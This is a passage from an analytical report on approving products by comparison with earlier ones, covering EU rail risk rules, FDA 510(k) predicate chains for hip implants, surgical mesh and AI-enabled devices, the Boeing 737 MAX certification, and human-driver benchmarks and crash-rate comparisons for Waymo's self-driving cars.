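One objection to strict conditions is that they hold mainly when little has changed, which is when approval is easiest anyway. Germany once considered running trains on conventional lines entirely by radio. No code of practice or reference system existed for this, so the engineers had to estimate the risk explicitly. They derived the acceptable level from statistics on past German accidents caused by signalling and control systems. This was still a comparison, but with the railway's overall record and not with a similar machine. (Germany never introduced the system.)

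The European Railway Agency's guide works through another example, the on-board computer of the European Train Control System, which it assumes to be a new design. Both the driver and the automatic brakes rely on the speed the computer calculates. If that speed is too low, neither will detect that the train is going too fast, and it could derail. Without a reference system or code of practice, the limit of one failure in a billion hours applies. A company with new technology therefore cannot use the easier method and has to meet a limit that, as Butler and Finelli showed, nobody can verify by testing.

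That is a real burden, but relaxing the conditions wouldn't remove the uncertainty. If the company could compare its system with one that works differently, it would have an easier argument to make, but the regulator would learn very little about the new design.

Another objection is that the conditions can block useful changes. Suppose a new signalling system would prevent ten accidents a decade caused by drivers' mistakes, but would cause one when its radio link fails. It would be much safer overall, but comparison with the old system couldn't justify the radio risk, because the old system has no radio link. The French GAME principle would let the operator offset one risk against the other. Under the EU rule, the company can estimate the risks explicitly and, depending on the criteria that apply, may be able to judge all the hazards together. The change remains possible, but requires more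 work and expertise, which a small company may not have.

Companies also have a way to avoid the conditions. In *Report on the Return of Experience (REX)*, Jovicic (2018) reviewed for the EU's rail agency how the rule worked in practice and found that companies judged fewer than 5% of changes to be significant, so the rest never went through the full process. Many of those changes were presumably trivial, but Jovicic also reported a shortage of qualified risk experts, which he said could only encourage companies to keep classifying safety-related changes as insignificant. The safeguard against small changes adding up to a significant one has the same weakness, because the company usually decides when they do.

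Only 38 of the 115 organisations the agency consulted replied, so the evidence is incomplete. Jovicic found that a small minority of companies understood the method well and applied it correctly, while most of the others struggled with it. Because the method worked for the companies that understood it, the agency saw no urgent need to change the rule and recommended more training instead.

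## What happened when approvals were chained: medical devices and the Boeing 737 MAX

Simulations of drug trials and software updates show how a chain of comparisons could let a bad product through. In practice, American regulators have approved products in chains for decades. A metal hip implant, a family of surgical meshes and the Boeing 737 MAX each reached the market as a version of something regulators had already accepted, and each did serious harm. These cases are well known because they went wrong, so they can show how a chain fails but not how often. Researchers have used recall records to study the frequency of failures.

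### The DePuy ASR hip

In an artificial hip, a ball fixed to the thigh bone turns in a cup fixed to the pelvis. Both parts were metal in the ASR, a hip implant made by Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary DePuy. DePuy made two versions with the same cup. One was a "resurfacing" implant, which let surgeons keep more of the thigh bone, and the other was a more conventional total hip replacement.

The FDA treated them very differently, as Meier (2010) reported in *The Implants Loophole*. Resurfacing was a new procedure, so the agency required a clinical trial. DePuy submitted its results in late 2007, withdrew the application two years later and never sold that version in the US. But in 2005 the FDA had let DePuy sell the total hip, which used the same cup, without testing it on patients. DePuy cited clinical data for an older metal hip, the Ultima, whose cup had a completely different design. Companies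 did not have to tell the FDA when they took a part from a device the agency had never approved.

In July 2008 the FDA cleared the ASR XL cup system, again without a clinical study. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the system's predicates back more than five decades through 95 devices, including 52 different cup components.

The length of this chain of predicates probably mattered less than how DePuy used it. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, explain that the ASR XL combined three features and that DePuy compared them with different predicates. No earlier device had all three. A joint's wear depends on how its parts fit together, so evidence about each part separately can miss much of the risk.

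Two doctors in north-east England, Antoni Nargol and David Langton, concluded by early 2009 that the cup was too shallow. The ball could press against its edge and scrape off particles of cobalt and chromium, which destroyed nearby muscle and bone. (Both men later advised lawyers who were suing DePuy.)

In 2010 the joint registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients with the implant had needed a second operation within five years, more than four times the rate for hip replacements overall. DePuy estimated that 93,000 people worldwide had received one version or the other, about a third of them in the US. If the 13% rate held worldwide, about 12,000 people needed another operation within five years, compared with about 3,000 at the usual rate. Some patients never recovered, because the metal had permanently damaged their bones, muscles and nerves.

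Other companies' metal-on-metal hip implants also had high failure rates. *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (Rising, Reynolds and Sedrakyan, 2012) reports that more than 500,000 Americans received metal-on-metal implants, and that they fail more often than implants made of other materials. One type failed in nearly half of patients within six years.

The total hip reached American patients without a trial, though even a small one could have revealed the problem. At a failure rate of 13%, a trial of 300 people would have recorded about 39 second operations in five years, compared with fewer than 10 for an ordinary hip. The trial would have had to be long, however, because one that ended after a year might have found nothing wrong.

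Approval by comparison was mostly to blame for the cup reaching the American market, since the FDA never approved the version for which it demanded a trial. But Congress had always intended devices this risky to go through premarket approval, and in 1990 it told the FDA to set a schedule for requiring it. In December 2012, according to Ardaugh and colleagues, 19 types of high-risk device could still use 510(k). The FDA did not require premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hips until 2016.

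The number of people harmed also depended on how DePuy responded to reports that its implant was failing. Australia's registry was reporting high failure rates by 2008. When Nargol warned the company in February 2009, it told him that many other doctors had used the implant successfully. DePuy withdrew it from Australia later that year, citing declining demand, and recalled it worldwide in August 2010. *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants*, a study of the British experience, argues that the whole system for acting on evidence of implant failure broke down. A quicker response might have ended sales a year or two earlier, although thousands of patients already had the implant by then.

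### Surgical mesh and the ProteGen sling

Surgeons use synthetic mesh to support weak tissue, for instance when repairing a hernia. In the 1990s companies began selling mesh that surgeons implant through the vagina. This mesh treats stress incontinence, in which urine leaks when a woman coughs or exercises, and prolapse, in which organs such as the bladder drop into the vagina.

In November 1996, the FDA cleared an early product of this kind, Boston Scientific's ProteGen sling for incontinence. Its predicate was Mersilene, a polyester mesh for hernias that, according to *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair*, nobody had tested in the pelvic floor. Boston Scientific relied on a 90-day study in rats and on the material's use in cardiovascular implants (Heneghan and Jefferson, 2023, *Trans Vaginal Mesh, Part 1*).

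The main difference from the baseline was therefore the part of the body. Under the European rail rule, this would have counted against the comparison, because the rule requires a similar physical environment. It arguably would have counted against it under the FDA's own later reasoning about devices that destroy heart tissue too, which was that a new treatment brought new dangers and so changed the intended use.

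ProteGen failed quickly. Heneghan and Jefferson report that in a 1999 study of 34 women, the mesh had eroded through the vaginal wall in half of them. Boston Scientific recalled it that March. By then, other companies had used it as a predicate. Ethicon, for example, had named it as a predicate for its own sling, TVT, which the FDA cleared in January 1998 (Akre, 2016, *ProteGen*). The recall did not disqualify ProteGen as a predicate, because Boston Scientific had acted voluntarily. American law excludes a device only if the FDA has removed it from the market or a court has found it adulterated or misbranded.

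In *Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse* (2017), Heneghan, Goldacre and colleagues traced 61 mesh devices back to two earlier products, Mersilene and ProteGen. They found no clinical trial evidence for any of the devices at the time of clearance. The first randomised trials appeared a median of five years after clearance, and in one case 14 years after.

Other surgical meshes were cleared through similar chains of predicates. Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, studied all 77 that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015. Half had only one direct predicate, but a typical mesh had 33 ancestors over about seven generations. Nearly all of the 400 older devices in the network descended from six meshes on sale before 1976. Eleven of the older meshes had more than 100 descendants each, and the public files contained no clinical data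 for any of the eleven.

Of the new meshes whose predicates Zargar and Carr could identify, 16% descended from at least one of three meshes that companies had recalled for flaws in design or materials. The true figure is probably higher, because the three don't include ProteGen, which has 103 descendants in the network. ProteGen is listed there as "Surgical Fabrics", under the clearance number that Akre gives for it.

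But a device cleared by comparison with a bad one was not always bad itself. In 2011 an FDA review and advisory panel found that trials lasting up to a year had established the safety and effectiveness of incontinence slings that, like TVT, are inserted through several incisions. The FDA put the average reported erosion rate for incontinence slings at about 2% after a year. Even allowing for the small size of the 1999 study, this is far lower than ProteGen's 50%. Risk apparently fell between these generations, but the FDA had no good way of knowing this when it cleared TVT, because equivalence to ProteGen was not evidence of safety.

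Mesh for prolapse turned out worse. In 2012, after reports of serious complications, the FDA ordered companies to study their products. Heneghan and colleagues examined 119 of these orders and found that in 79 cases the company stopped selling the device. In 2016 the FDA moved prolapse mesh inserted through the vagina into its highest risk class, and in April 2019 it ordered the last two manufacturers to stop selling it.

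The deciding test compared mesh with a better baseline, repair with the patient's own tissue. An advisory panel had said in February 2019 that mesh should work better than this repair after three years and be about as safe. Later results from three of the withdrawn products showed similar outcomes with and without mesh. The FDA still judged that the benefits did not outweigh the risks, because mesh can erode and repair without it avoids that problem. Comparing one mesh with another could not have shown that women might do just as well without mesh.

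By 2017 more than 100,000 legal cases over mesh were under way (Heneghan, Aronson and colleagues, *Transvaginal mesh failure*, 2017). The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of injuries, but the harm was plainly widespread. Comparison with earlier devices let companies skip clinical trials, so it is hard to separate its effect from that of poor testing. Still, the FDA could have asked for clinical data. Not asking for it when the material was going into a new part of the body was an error of judgement as well as a weakness of the procedure.

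### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA tightens its design rules over time, and a completely new airliner has to meet the latest ones. Under the changed product rule, a company that modifies an approved airliner must reassess what it changes and anything the change affects. Everything else can stay under older rules, on the assumption that it remains as acceptable as before. Approval therefore relies on comparison with the earlier airliner for the unchanged parts, but the manufacturer does not have to show that the new version is as safe as the old one.

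The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967. The MAX, which it certified in March 2017, was the fourth generation and had to meet a mixture of rules dating from 1967 to 2012. After two MAX aircraft crashed, the FAA asked a panel of experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign regulators to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The panel, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

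Compared with its predecessor, the MAX had new engines, a modified structure to carry them and a new software function called MCAS. In some manoeuvres, MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. Boeing designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds and made it much more aggressive.

MCAS relied on sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. These sensors were the same as on the previous 737, and none of Boeing's changes affected them, so the certification process gave engineers no reason to reassess them. But the previous 737 had no MCAS, and on the MAX a false reading from a single sensor could make MCAS push the nose down.

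The panel judged from preliminary evidence that this interaction contributed to both accidents. A Lion Air flight crashed shortly after taking off from Jakarta in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed shortly after taking off from Addis Ababa in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

According to the panel, nobody designed human-factors tests, which examine how people and equipment work together, to check whether the design of MCAS was adequate. In judging what would happen if MCAS went wrong, Boeing relied on an assumption about pilots' reactions, apparently taken from FAA guidance for test flights. Pilots would need one second to notice a fault and three more to respond. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so before they acted it would move:

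4 seconds × 0.27 degrees per second = 1.08 degrees

Boeing considered this manageable. The panel found no studies supporting the FAA's timings. The pilots on the two flights did not respond as Boeing had assumed, and they faced a much more confusing situation than a test pilot expecting a fault does.

Boeing also analysed most risks and failures one system at a time, and did not assess MCAS under a newer rule on whether crews can use cockpit systems safely. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule, but that the rule was inadequate. The rule worked for separate changes but did not properly address their cumulative effects, interactions between systems or the people flying the aircraft. The FAA had no criteria for deciding when a design had become too old to support modern safety features.

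Even so, the rule was probably not the main cause. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reported that Boeing did not adequately brief regulators about MCAS. Boeing did not update some of its safety documents when it made MCAS more powerful, and the description of MCAS was removed from the draft pilot manual. As a result, the FAA officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not fully understand MCAS. The FAA had also delegated much of the approval work to Boeing engineers, some of whom were reportedly put under undue pressure. In a January 2021 agreement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its employees had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

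The panel believed that the FAA's technical staff would probably have demanded a special analysis if they had fully understood MCAS. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevators, which pilots use to raise the nose. So the existing rule might have been enough if the FAA had known what it was approving. A new aircraft could have had the same fault if its maker had described the software just as badly.

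The MAX nevertheless shows the risk of relying on a safe baseline. Regulators had little evidence about the early meshes, but they had decades of experience with the 737. They still could not predict from that experience what would happen when Boeing connected an old sensor to a new function.

### How far a device can move from its predicates

Lefkovich and Rothenberg use the term "predicate creep" for the build-up of small differences over successive clearances, which can leave a device with no resemblance to the original. They studied the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot that the FDA cleared in 2009. Its family tree contains 50 devices from 15 of the FDA's product categories, including bipolar forceps, a tool for holding tissue aside and a 1981 machine for freezing tissue.

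This clearly shows that technology can change a great deal through successive 510(k) clearances. It doesn't show that the robot is dangerous, and surgeons might well prefer it to the older tools. But reviewers can learn almost nothing about the safety of a robot arm from the safety record of a freezing machine, so they need other evidence. Lefkovich and Rothenberg cite an earlier study of robotic surgical systems and their predicates, which found that only 7.3% of the clearances were supported by clinical data and 27.9% had no supporting data at all. Some of the missing evidence may exist in unpublished FDA files.

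A device can also change gradually without a new clearance. The Institute of Medicine pointed out that manufacturers largely decide when a series of minor changes has become significant enough to need another 510(k). European rail companies have similar discretion. The Institute also found that the FDA's data systems were too poor for the agency to trace the decisions behind a device's chain of predicates, so its reviewers could not easily have checked how far a device had departed from its predicates.

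### Recall records

The largest study of whether a device's predicates predict recalls is *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, by Everhart and colleagues (2023). They used software to extract the predicates of 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared through 510(k) from 2003 to 2018. By the end of 2020, companies had recalled 4,007 of these devices, or 11.4%, counting only Class I and Class II recalls, the two more serious classes. (Class I is the most serious class of recall but the least risky class of device.)

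| Feature of the predicates | Change in the probability of recall, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more ongoing recalls, compared with none | +9.3 | 2.8 to 15.8 |
| A larger number of predicates | +1.3 | 0.6 to 1.9 |
| A greater age for the newest predicate | −0.8 | −1.3 to −0.3 |

The last two rows show the effect of an increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how much devices typically vary.

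Predicates with three or more ongoing recalls are associated with a much higher risk of recall, but only about 280 of the devices (0.8%) had them. Even if these predicates caused the whole increase, they would account for only about 26 of the 4,007 recalls. Banning them would be sensible but would prevent few recalls.

The finding on the number of predicates fits the ASR's history and an internal FDA analysis, described by the Institute of Medicine, which found more reports of harm for devices with more than five predicates. Combining features from several devices creates interactions that none of them had. But complicated devices may also need more predicates, and they would probably have more faults anyway.

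Everhart and colleagues found more recalls among devices whose newest predicate was more recent, the reverse of what we would expect if outdated predicates were the problem. One explanation is that a new predicate has not been used long enough for its flaws to show. The newest predicate in their study was 3.6 years old on average. The three recalled meshes that Zargar and Carr identified had been on the market for three to five years before their recalls, and other companies could copy them during that time. This weakens one of the best arguments for 510(k), that a predicate has a record of use, because many companies choose a predicate before it has much of one.

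Another possibility is that recent predicates are common in fields where technology changes quickly, such as software, and that companies in those fields recall more products whatever predicates they use. The study found only associations, and the association with predicate age is small, so requiring old predicates on this evidence would be unwise.

A companion study, *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023), examined 156 devices that had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. About 44% had a predicate that had also had a Class I recall, according to *Studies linking recalled 510(k) devices to problematic predicate products are 'warning shot'* (Schmitt, 2023). Kadakia and colleagues concluded that devices with such predicates had a substantially higher risk of a Class I recall.

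This may mean that companies copy flaws from older devices, or that some kinds of device are hard to make safe. A company that sells a new infusion pump will usually compare it with an older infusion pump, and if pumps are often recalled, both may be recalled for unrelated reasons. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to check whether the two devices failed in the same way.

Eric Henry, an adviser at the law firm King & Spalding, told Schmitt that he was not alarmed by either study. He pointed out that a recall can be a correction that leaves the product on sale, and thought people should worry only about Class I recalls. He also argued that a company may have fixed a recalled predicate by the time another company uses it, or that the recall may come later and not involve the features the new device shares with it.

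These are fair objections, and nearly 89% of the devices in the larger study had no recall of either class. But recalls can also understate harm. DePuy's withdrawal of the ASR from Australia in 2009 was officially a response to low demand, and many companies stopped selling prolapse mesh after the FDA ordered studies. A device that works slightly less well than its predicate may never attract attention, although this is the kind of drift that the arithmetic predicts. Recall records therefore support only the conclusion that some chains pass on higher risk. They cannot show whether quality has gradually declined across the market.

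### Predicate chains among AI-enabled devices

AI-enabled devices have shorter histories, but they can already be quite different from their predicates. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks*, studied devices the FDA cleared from 2019 to 2021. More than a third had a direct predicate that used no AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed from one device to the next in the chain.

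A change of task matters because accuracy at one task is weak evidence of accuracy at another. Suppose a company's program measures lung nodules that a radiologist has already marked, and a later program searches the same scans for nodules by itself. Both programs serve the same doctors, but the later one can miss a cancer entirely, and tests of measurement accuracy would not have revealed that.

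Muehlematter and colleagues found few recalls that might have involved the AI itself. A more recent study, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), covered 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Companies had issued 182 recalls affecting 60 of them, most often for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled devices had no clinical validation.

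The 60 devices are 6.3% of the total. Everhart and colleagues found 11.4% for medical devices in general, but the figures are not comparable because many of the AI devices had been on sale for only a few years. Early recalls are worrying because testing before release might have caught some of the faults that appear within months.

Neither study shows that longer chains make AI devices less safe. Recalls may be a worse measure of safety for AI than for implants. A patient whose metal hip fails is in pain and goes back to the surgeon. If software misses an early tumour, the patient and doctor may never learn that it was visible on the scan, so nobody will report a fault.

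### Replacing 510(k) or choosing better predicates

In 2011 the Institute of Medicine recommended that the FDA stop trying to repair 510(k) and replace it, for moderate-risk devices, with a new system that would assess safety and effectiveness and follow devices throughout their time on the market. The Institute thought that years of use provided some reassurance about the safety of cleared devices, as Shapiro later argued, but that 510(k) itself did not. It did not argue that most of these devices were unsafe. The FDA chose to keep the procedure, which only Congress could replace.

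The FDA has since tried to influence which predicates companies choose. In 2018 it considered publishing the names of devices with predicates more than ten years old, to encourage companies to use newer ones. It dropped the idea after public comments. *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device* (2023) explains that an old implant may have a long record of safe use, while recent software may be better protected against hackers. This reasoning fits the recall evidence better than the 2018 plan did.

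The new draft recommends that companies look for a predicate that:

- the FDA cleared on the basis of well-established test methods
- has performed as safely as expected in use
- has no unresolved safety problem in its design or use
- has had no recall because of its design

In *CDRH's New Draft Guidances to Continue to Modernize the 510(k) Program* (2023), a webinar for manufacturers, the FDA gave the example of a device for measuring bone whose only possible predicate had been recalled because of its design. The company can still use that predicate, but should say that no better one was available and describe how it tested for the problem that led to the recall.

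This advice would have discouraged companies from naming ProteGen as a predicate after March 1999, but it would not have stopped Ethicon, which named it in January 1998, before the recall. The advice also concerns only the predicates a company names directly. Zargar and Carr found recalled meshes an average of three generations back, so a company could follow the advice and still inherit a flaw from an earlier device.

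Another of the FDA's 2023 drafts, which deals more directly with what went wrong with mesh, says a company may need clinical data if it wants to use a device in a different part of the body where the procedure is riskier, or if a new danger has been discovered in the predicate. Neither draft changes the legal test for equivalence. The guidance on predicates was still a draft in mid-2025, and even a final version would not be binding on companies.

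Aviation's reform has more legal force. In September 2020 the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* examined the changed product rule and its exceptions, and that December Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, which would include MCAS. It also penalises managers who interfere with engineers working on the FAA's behalf.

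The Act requires the FAA to work with foreign regulators towards assessing each change under the changed product rule in the context of the whole aircraft. The 2019 panel had recommended this, and suggested assuming that a change affects the whole aircraft until the manufacturer shows otherwise. It also wanted engineers to examine the parts that can affect a change as well as the parts the change affects, which for the MAX would have led them to the old sensor.

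A stricter review makes modifying an old design more expensive. This is partly intentional, since a manufacturer can otherwise save money by avoiding modern rules. But keeping some old features may be safer. The Act barred the FAA from certifying airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern system for alerting the crew to faults, which the 737 lacked. As the deadline approached, two versions of the MAX were still awaiting approval. Boeing argued that pilots might make mistakes if they moved between versions with different alerting systems. In December 2022, Congress exempted the two versions on condition that Boeing make other safety improvements to every MAX, including another check on the angle readings that had wrongly triggered MCAS.

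## Which human driver, and how to measure one

A rule that a car must be "as safe as a human" has no content until somebody says which human. Suppose sober, attentive drivers cover 95% of a city's miles and have 2 injury crashes per million miles, while drunk or distracted drivers cover the other 5% and have 40. The average rate is:

0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 40 = 3.9

A self-driving car with a rate of 3 would be safer than the average driver but 50% more dangerous than the people who drive nearly all the miles.

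The average driver is the easiest to measure, because researchers only have to divide total crashes by total miles driven. An unimpaired, attentive driver is sober, awake and watching the road, but may still drive too fast. A careful and competent driver also keeps to a sensible speed and slows down near a school in case a child runs out. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) describes careful and competent driving as the legal benchmark for judging whether a person drives safely. Courts apply this benchmark to one instance of driving at a time, so they have never needed to know how often such a driver crashes.

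Researchers can't easily measure how safe good drivers are by following them. In its 2025 response to the British government on *Automated vehicles*, the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA) estimated that a typical British driver covers about 285,000 miles in a lifetime, and that a serious or fatal collision happens roughly once every one to two million miles. Most drivers, including many bad ones, therefore never have such a collision, so a clean record is weak evidence of careful driving. Researchers have instead either simulated a good driver in particular emergencies or counted the crashes of drivers in general.

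### The simulated drivers in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, which came before the wider regulation that the UN forum approved in June 2026, covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane on motorways. A system has to avoid any collision that a competent and careful driver could have prevented when another car cuts in, or when the car ahead brakes hard or changes lane and reveals a slower one. UNECE, the UN commission responsible for the regulation, offers two mathematical models of such a driver. The first represents a driver who always takes the same time to react, and the second a driver who tries to anticipate danger. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists the numbers for the second model.

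| When another car cuts in | Fixed-delay model | Anticipating model |
|---|---|---|
| What it treats as a cut-in | The other car is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane | The two cars' paths look likely to meet |
| Delay before braking | 0.4 s to judge the risk, then 0.75 s to react | 0.75 s |
| When it brakes | A collision is less than 2 s away | The gap is shorter than a calculated safe distance |
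| How hard it brakes | About 7.6 m/s² | Up to 4 m/s², or 6 m/s² in an emergency |

The fixed delay makes the first of these models slow to brake when the other car swerves suddenly. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide starts in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide. If it moves sideways at 1 metre per second, it is about 0.7 metres over the line when the model brakes. At 2 metres per second, the whole car is over the line by then.

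The anticipating model can have the opposite fault. Suppose its car is doing 108 km/h and another car, 75 metres ahead in the next lane, is doing 90 km/h. The safe distance allows for the model's reaction time and comfortable braking (4 m/s²), and for the other car braking hard (7 m/s²), plus 2 metres. With speeds in metres per second:

30 × 0.75 + 30²/(2 × 4) − 25²/(2 × 7) + 2 ≈ 92 metres

The gap is too short, so the model will brake at about 2 m/s² if it classifies the other car as cutting in. It checks whether the other car could drift across before its own car passes, which will take about 17 seconds. If the cars are 1.5 metres apart sideways, a drift of 10 centimetres per second is enough, though most careful people would not brake for that.

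*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) compared both models with real drivers, using 38 near-crashes from a large American study that had put cameras and radar in volunteers' cars. In each near-crash, another car had cut in and the volunteer had braked in time. The researchers reconstructed each event without the volunteer's braking and let each model respond instead. With no response, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

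The fixed-delay model crashed in three of them. It braked later than the human in 27 of the 34 events in which it braked, and was typically half a second late. The anticipating model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the human in 28 of 38 events, and more than two seconds earlier in five. In one event, it braked for a car still two lanes away.

Two-thirds of these volunteers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the group was closer to average than to careful and competent. If so, the three crashes are more worrying, since a model of a good driver should do at least as well as ordinary people. But the sample is small, and the researchers left out drivers who were distracted or who steered to avoid a crash instead of braking.

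A company that uses the fixed-delay model could therefore win approval for a system that has crashes an ordinary driver would avoid. The anticipating model could make the test too strict by treating crashes that no human would have seen coming as preventable. The regulation says that "guidance can be taken" from either. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) derives another driver from the regulation's main text, one who reacts in 0.35 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s².

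Each of these modelled drivers always gets the same result in a given situation, whereas real drivers' reactions vary. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) instead estimates the probability that a skilled, attentive driver would avoid the collision. This is more realistic, but the regulator must then decide whether a collision that such drivers would avoid seven times in ten, for example, counts as preventable.

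### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo built its own reference driver, NIEON, which stands for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". It is never drunk, sleepy or looking at a phone. No real person always drives that way, so NIEON sets a higher standard than the average driver.

The model's reaction time depends on the situation. Engström and colleagues at Waymo described the method in *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts*. Analysts mark the moment when another road user first does something unexpected and the moment when the danger becomes unmistakable. The longer the gap between the two, the longer the model takes to respond, which matches recordings of real crashes and near-crashes. The model responds quickly to a car that speeds through a red light and more slowly to one that creeps out of a side road. This addresses the main weakness that Olleja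 and colleagues found in the UN's fixed-delay model.

In 2022 Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, also at Waymo, compared NIEON with the company's software in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System Using a Human Driver Behavior Reference Model in Reconstructed Fatal Collisions*. They reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated NIEON and the software in place of the person who had to respond to someone else's mistake. NIEON avoided 62.5% of the collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%, while Waymo's software avoided 75% and reduced the risk by 93%.

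This comparison is more demanding than one with the average driver. But the same company designed the reference driver, ran the simulations and made the car, and the number of crashes was small. NIEON also represents how well a person reacts once a conflict has begun, while much of careful driving is avoiding conflicts. So a car that beats NIEON hasn't necessarily matched a careful and competent driver.

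Waymo uses NIEON, its model of a sober and fully attentive driver, when deciding whether new software is ready for release. It has no crash rate for real drivers of this kind, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. Its crash statistics therefore compare its cars with all drivers on the road.

### Making crash rates comparable

A fair comparison needs human drivers on similar roads. Waymo takes its benchmark from state records for the counties where it operates, and leaves out motorways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each county where its cars drive most, since busy districts usually have more crashes.

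Human crash rates vary widely between cities. In Waymo's figures to June 2026, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's own rates are close, at 0.67 and 0.56. Its reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco but only 71% in Phoenix, although its cars did slightly better in Phoenix. A national average would have hidden the difference between the two cities' human drivers. The method doesn't adjust for time of day, even though night driving is more dangerous, because the mileage records give only annual averages.

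Researchers also have to count crashes the same way for human drivers and driverless fleets. A collision between two human-driven cars is one crash but involves two vehicles. In 2022 American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet operator counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so the second figure is the right comparison. Using the first would make a driverless fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

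Many people never report their crashes, while American rules require Waymo to report even minor contact. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. To correct for this, Waymo divides the recorded human rate by 0.68:

2.56 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 3.77 injury crashes per million miles

Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 82% lower than the human rate with the correction and 74% lower without it. The correction is a national estimate, and people in San Francisco may report a larger or smaller share of their crashes than people elsewhere.

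Researchers must also choose which crashes to count. Scrapes and dents are common enough to study quickly, but records of them for human drivers are poor, and 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects changed no vehicle's speed by as much as 1 mph. Deaths matter most but are rare. Researchers therefore often use crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag. Using airbag deployments avoids having to judge whether a sore neck counts as an injury.

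### Waymo's crash and insurance records

In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They counted every crash involving a Waymo car, whoever was at fault, and sorted the crashes into 11 types. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at junctions, and no significant increase in any type.

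The other main study, *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024), used liability insurance claims, which people generally make against whoever they think was responsible. Using claims avoids the problem of crashes that nobody reports to the police. The researchers, from the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, found that Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injuries over 25.3 million miles. They expected human drivers to have 78 and 26 over the same distance, based on over 500,000 claims and adjusted for where people live.

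The newest figures, from Waymo's website, compare crashes over 271.3 million miles through June 2026. Waymo's cars had about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 58.

| Evidence | Outcome | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash study, 56.7 million miles | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 85% | 39% to 99% |
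| | Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| | Airbag crashes between vehicles at junctions | 91% | 76% to 98% |
| Insurance study, 25.3 million miles | Property damage claims | 88% | 78% to 95% |
| | Injury claims | 92% | 72% to 99% |
| Waymo's website, 271.3 million miles | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| | All injury crashes | 82% | 79% to 85% |

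Kusano and colleagues calculated the intervals for the crash study. The other intervals are rough calculations from the number of events, with the human rate taken as exact. The extra miles have made the result for serious injuries much more certain. In the 2025 study, the true reduction could have been as low as 39%.

Waymo took part in all of this research, so its role deserves scrutiny. It has limited room to hide crashes, because it must report them to the federal regulator, and it publishes the data that others need to repeat the calculations. The mileage is different. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, points out that companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive. Nobody can calculate a rate for a company that keeps its mileage to itself. (Waymo's website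 lists the institute among its research partners and quotes an IIHS official praising its openness.)

Another objection, which analysts raised with reporters in July 2026, is that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026). Waymo's comparison matches areas and types of road but not individual journeys, so the same article overstates the match when it describes the human drivers as driving identical routes.

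Waymo's cars are also newer than most, and they sometimes travel empty, with nobody inside to hurt. To account for the cars' age, the insurance study also compared them with cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The reductions were only slightly smaller, at 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. Airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, so empty seats probably explain little of the difference.

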